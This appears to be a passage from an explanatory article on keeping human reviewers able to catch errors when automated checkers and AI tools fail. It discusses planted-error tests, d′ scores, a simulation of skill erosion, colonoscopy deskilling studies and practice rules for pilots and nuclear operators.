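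Projected images also test only one part of a checkpoint. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests. Those tests also covered body scanners and pat-downs, where software can't project anything. In an office, planting wrong totals will show how well reviewers catch wrong totals, but will reveal little about how well they notice missing clauses. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, likewise point out that planted errors measure only how well people detect the kinds of error somebody thought to plant.

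Small tests are also imprecise. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her detection rate is 70%, but the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 85%. With 70 out of 100, it narrows to between 60% and 78%. Whether this matters depends on how much the error would cost. For the $5,000 error, the check saves more than its $60 cost at any detection rate between 48% and 85%. For a $3,500 error, it saves more than $60 at the top of that range but less at the bottom.

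The test needs clean drafts as well, to count false alarms. Psychologists combine hits and false alarms in a sensitivity score called *d′* (pronounced "d prime"):

$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of clean drafts scores about 2.2. One who catches 90% but flags 40% of clean drafts scores about 1.5. The second reviewer catches more errors but is worse at telling good drafts from bad ones.

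### A better tool can leave weaker reviewers

A detection rate measured this year may not hold next year, particularly if reviewers have come to rely on software that finds errors for them. Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of an organisation whose staff check work with an automated checker that sometimes stops working. When it does, catching errors depends on the staff's "verification capacity", their ability to detect a given kind of error without the checker.

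In their illustration, the evidence from people and software adds up:

$$d'^2=0.25+\text{skill}+\text{tool}$$

The 0.25 is what people could see without special training. Skill fades each period unless the organisation pays for practice or training. When the tool fails, the tool's term drops to zero. The organisation chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total costs, including all the harm from missed errors. The table shows what happens after the tool has worked for a long time. All detection rates assume that staff wrongly flag 5% of clean work.

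| | Weakest tool | Middling tool | Best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of tool | 2.25 | 6.25 | 16 |
| Skill that staff keep | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Errors caught while the tool works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors caught five periods later | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| Errors caught ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

With the best tool, human skill adds so little on an ordinary day that practice is no longer worthwhile. When the tool fails, staff catch barely a fifth of the errors, not much more than untrained people would.

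Nobody in this model is lazy or short-sighted, and the organisation with the best tool is still better off overall. Over a long run of good and bad periods, it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest tool. It does worse only during failures, when it misses 41.3% of errors and the other organisation misses 23.0%. An employer who cares about the average should therefore buy the better tool, but an employer who can't tolerate a bad week needs a separate minimum standard. In the illustration, ensuring that staff could always catch at least half of the errors would add about 15% to costs with the best tool and nothing with the other two.

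Organisations that don't bear all the harm from errors keep less skill. With the middling tool, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm would catch 23% of errors when the tool first fails, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it. The cost rule has the same problem with third parties, but here the effect takes years to appear.

Promising to retrain people after a failure doesn't help much, because training takes time. Suppose the organisation needs a skill level of 1, skill fades by 10% per period, and new training first helps in the fifth period of the failure. Staff then have to get through the first four periods on what they already know, so they must start with

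$$\frac{1}{0.9^3}\approx1.372$$

These results all come from a simulation with invented inputs, and nobody has measured such a collapse in an office. The main result also holds only if the tool replaces human skill. A tool that gives experts more to work with could make their skill more valuable, and the organisation might then keep more of it.

Gan and Gan write that an organisation can also get by with less skill if it buys a second tool, postpones decisions or accepts more false alarms. In the illustration, letting staff flag 20% of clean work instead of 5% raises their detection rate at the start of a failure from 21.5% to 50.6%. For most office documents, postponing is simplest. A brief can often wait a day, for example, if the citation checker is down.

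Waiting doesn't help if nobody notices the failure. A citation checker might keep showing green ticks after its database has stopped adding new decisions, or staff might start using it on foreign cases it doesn't cover. The company should therefore use its planted errors to test the software by itself, as well as the reviewers.

### Do people really lose the skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma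 in 28.4% of the 795 procedures before and 22.4% of the 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Critics have offered other explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, add that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is odd if the doctors had become less skilled.

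A Norwegian trial has since found no clear loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

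| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each procedure, the less experienced doctors no longer appear to have kept any of their improvement. Without that adjustment they appear to have kept some, because some of those who found the fewest polyps did only a few procedures in the last phase, which raised the group's average. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The two intervals overlap, so a modest loss fits both studies, but a loss as large as the Polish estimate fits the Norwegian data badly.

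The studies also differed in whether the doctors were still using AI. The Polish doctors used it for some patients and not others during the same months, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors may have changed how they looked at the screen without forgetting how to find adenomas, which would also answer Osmani's doubt about the three months. This is only mildly comforting for offices, because people there tend to switch back and forth as the Polish doctors did. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

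Budzyń and two coauthors say they designed their study to generate hypotheses, in a reply printed alongside a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Van de Sande and colleagues distinguish deferring to a wrong suggestion from shifting attention to other tasks because a tool has taken one over. They don't think shifting attention is harmful in itself, provided that the hospital preserves the skills people need when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

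Research on calculators gives some reason to hope that chatbots won't erode people's skills. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' skills. But students using a calculator still have to decide what to calculate, while a chatbot can produce the whole argument for them. Margondai and colleagues consider it an open question whether this difference makes chatbots more harmful to skill.

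### Practising without the tool

In a 2014 simulator study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, airline pilots who relied on automation kept most of their hand-flying skill but did worse at the thinking that goes with it, such as keeping track of where they were and working out what had failed. A 2016 study of 126 airline pilots found that recent practice was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well they flew an approach by hand. Even experienced reviewers may therefore need regular practice.

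In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, citing an increase in handling errors. Three years later, government inspectors found that the FAA had no process for making sure pilots kept up their manual flying and couldn't easily tell how often they flew by hand. An employer who only encourages staff to "stay sharp" will probably know even less about whether they do.

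Some rules are firmer. As Gan and Gan describe, a US airline pilot may fly a type of aircraft only after making at least three take-offs and landings in it in the previous 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the controls. Operators also take a test every year and practise emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. The annual test is the most useful part to copy, since counting hours or landings doesn't show whether somebody can still diagnose a fault.

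*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece from July 2026, argues that employers should require regular work without AI rather than rely on individuals' good intentions. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly propose scheduled "AI-off" practice, and recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI. These proposals are reasonable but unproven, because no study has shown whether office reviewers need such practice, or how much.

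Occasional checking without software takes little time, and it can also test how well a reviewer finds errors unaided. For example, a reviewer who spends two hours every fortnight checking drafts with planted errors this way uses 2.5% of her working time. If her results hold steady over a year, the company can cut back the sessions, and if they fall, it learns this before the software fails.

### Fitting it into a day

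The reviewer with 120 drafts could spend roughly four hours of her day on the 12 where an error would cost $20,000, then pick three of the other 108 at random and check each for 20 minutes. After 71 working days, she would have checked 213 of the randomly chosen drafts. If she has found no serious errors in them and her checks catch 70% of such errors, the company can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of the drafts outside the daily 12 contain one. If she finds several, the company has to fix the process that produces the drafts or start checking more of them. Her practice sessions average 12 minutes a day, which leaves her nearly three hours for questions from colleagues, meetings and lunch.

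If the number of drafts doubled, checking the important ones alone would take all eight hours. The company would then have to train another reviewer or ask for fewer drafts.
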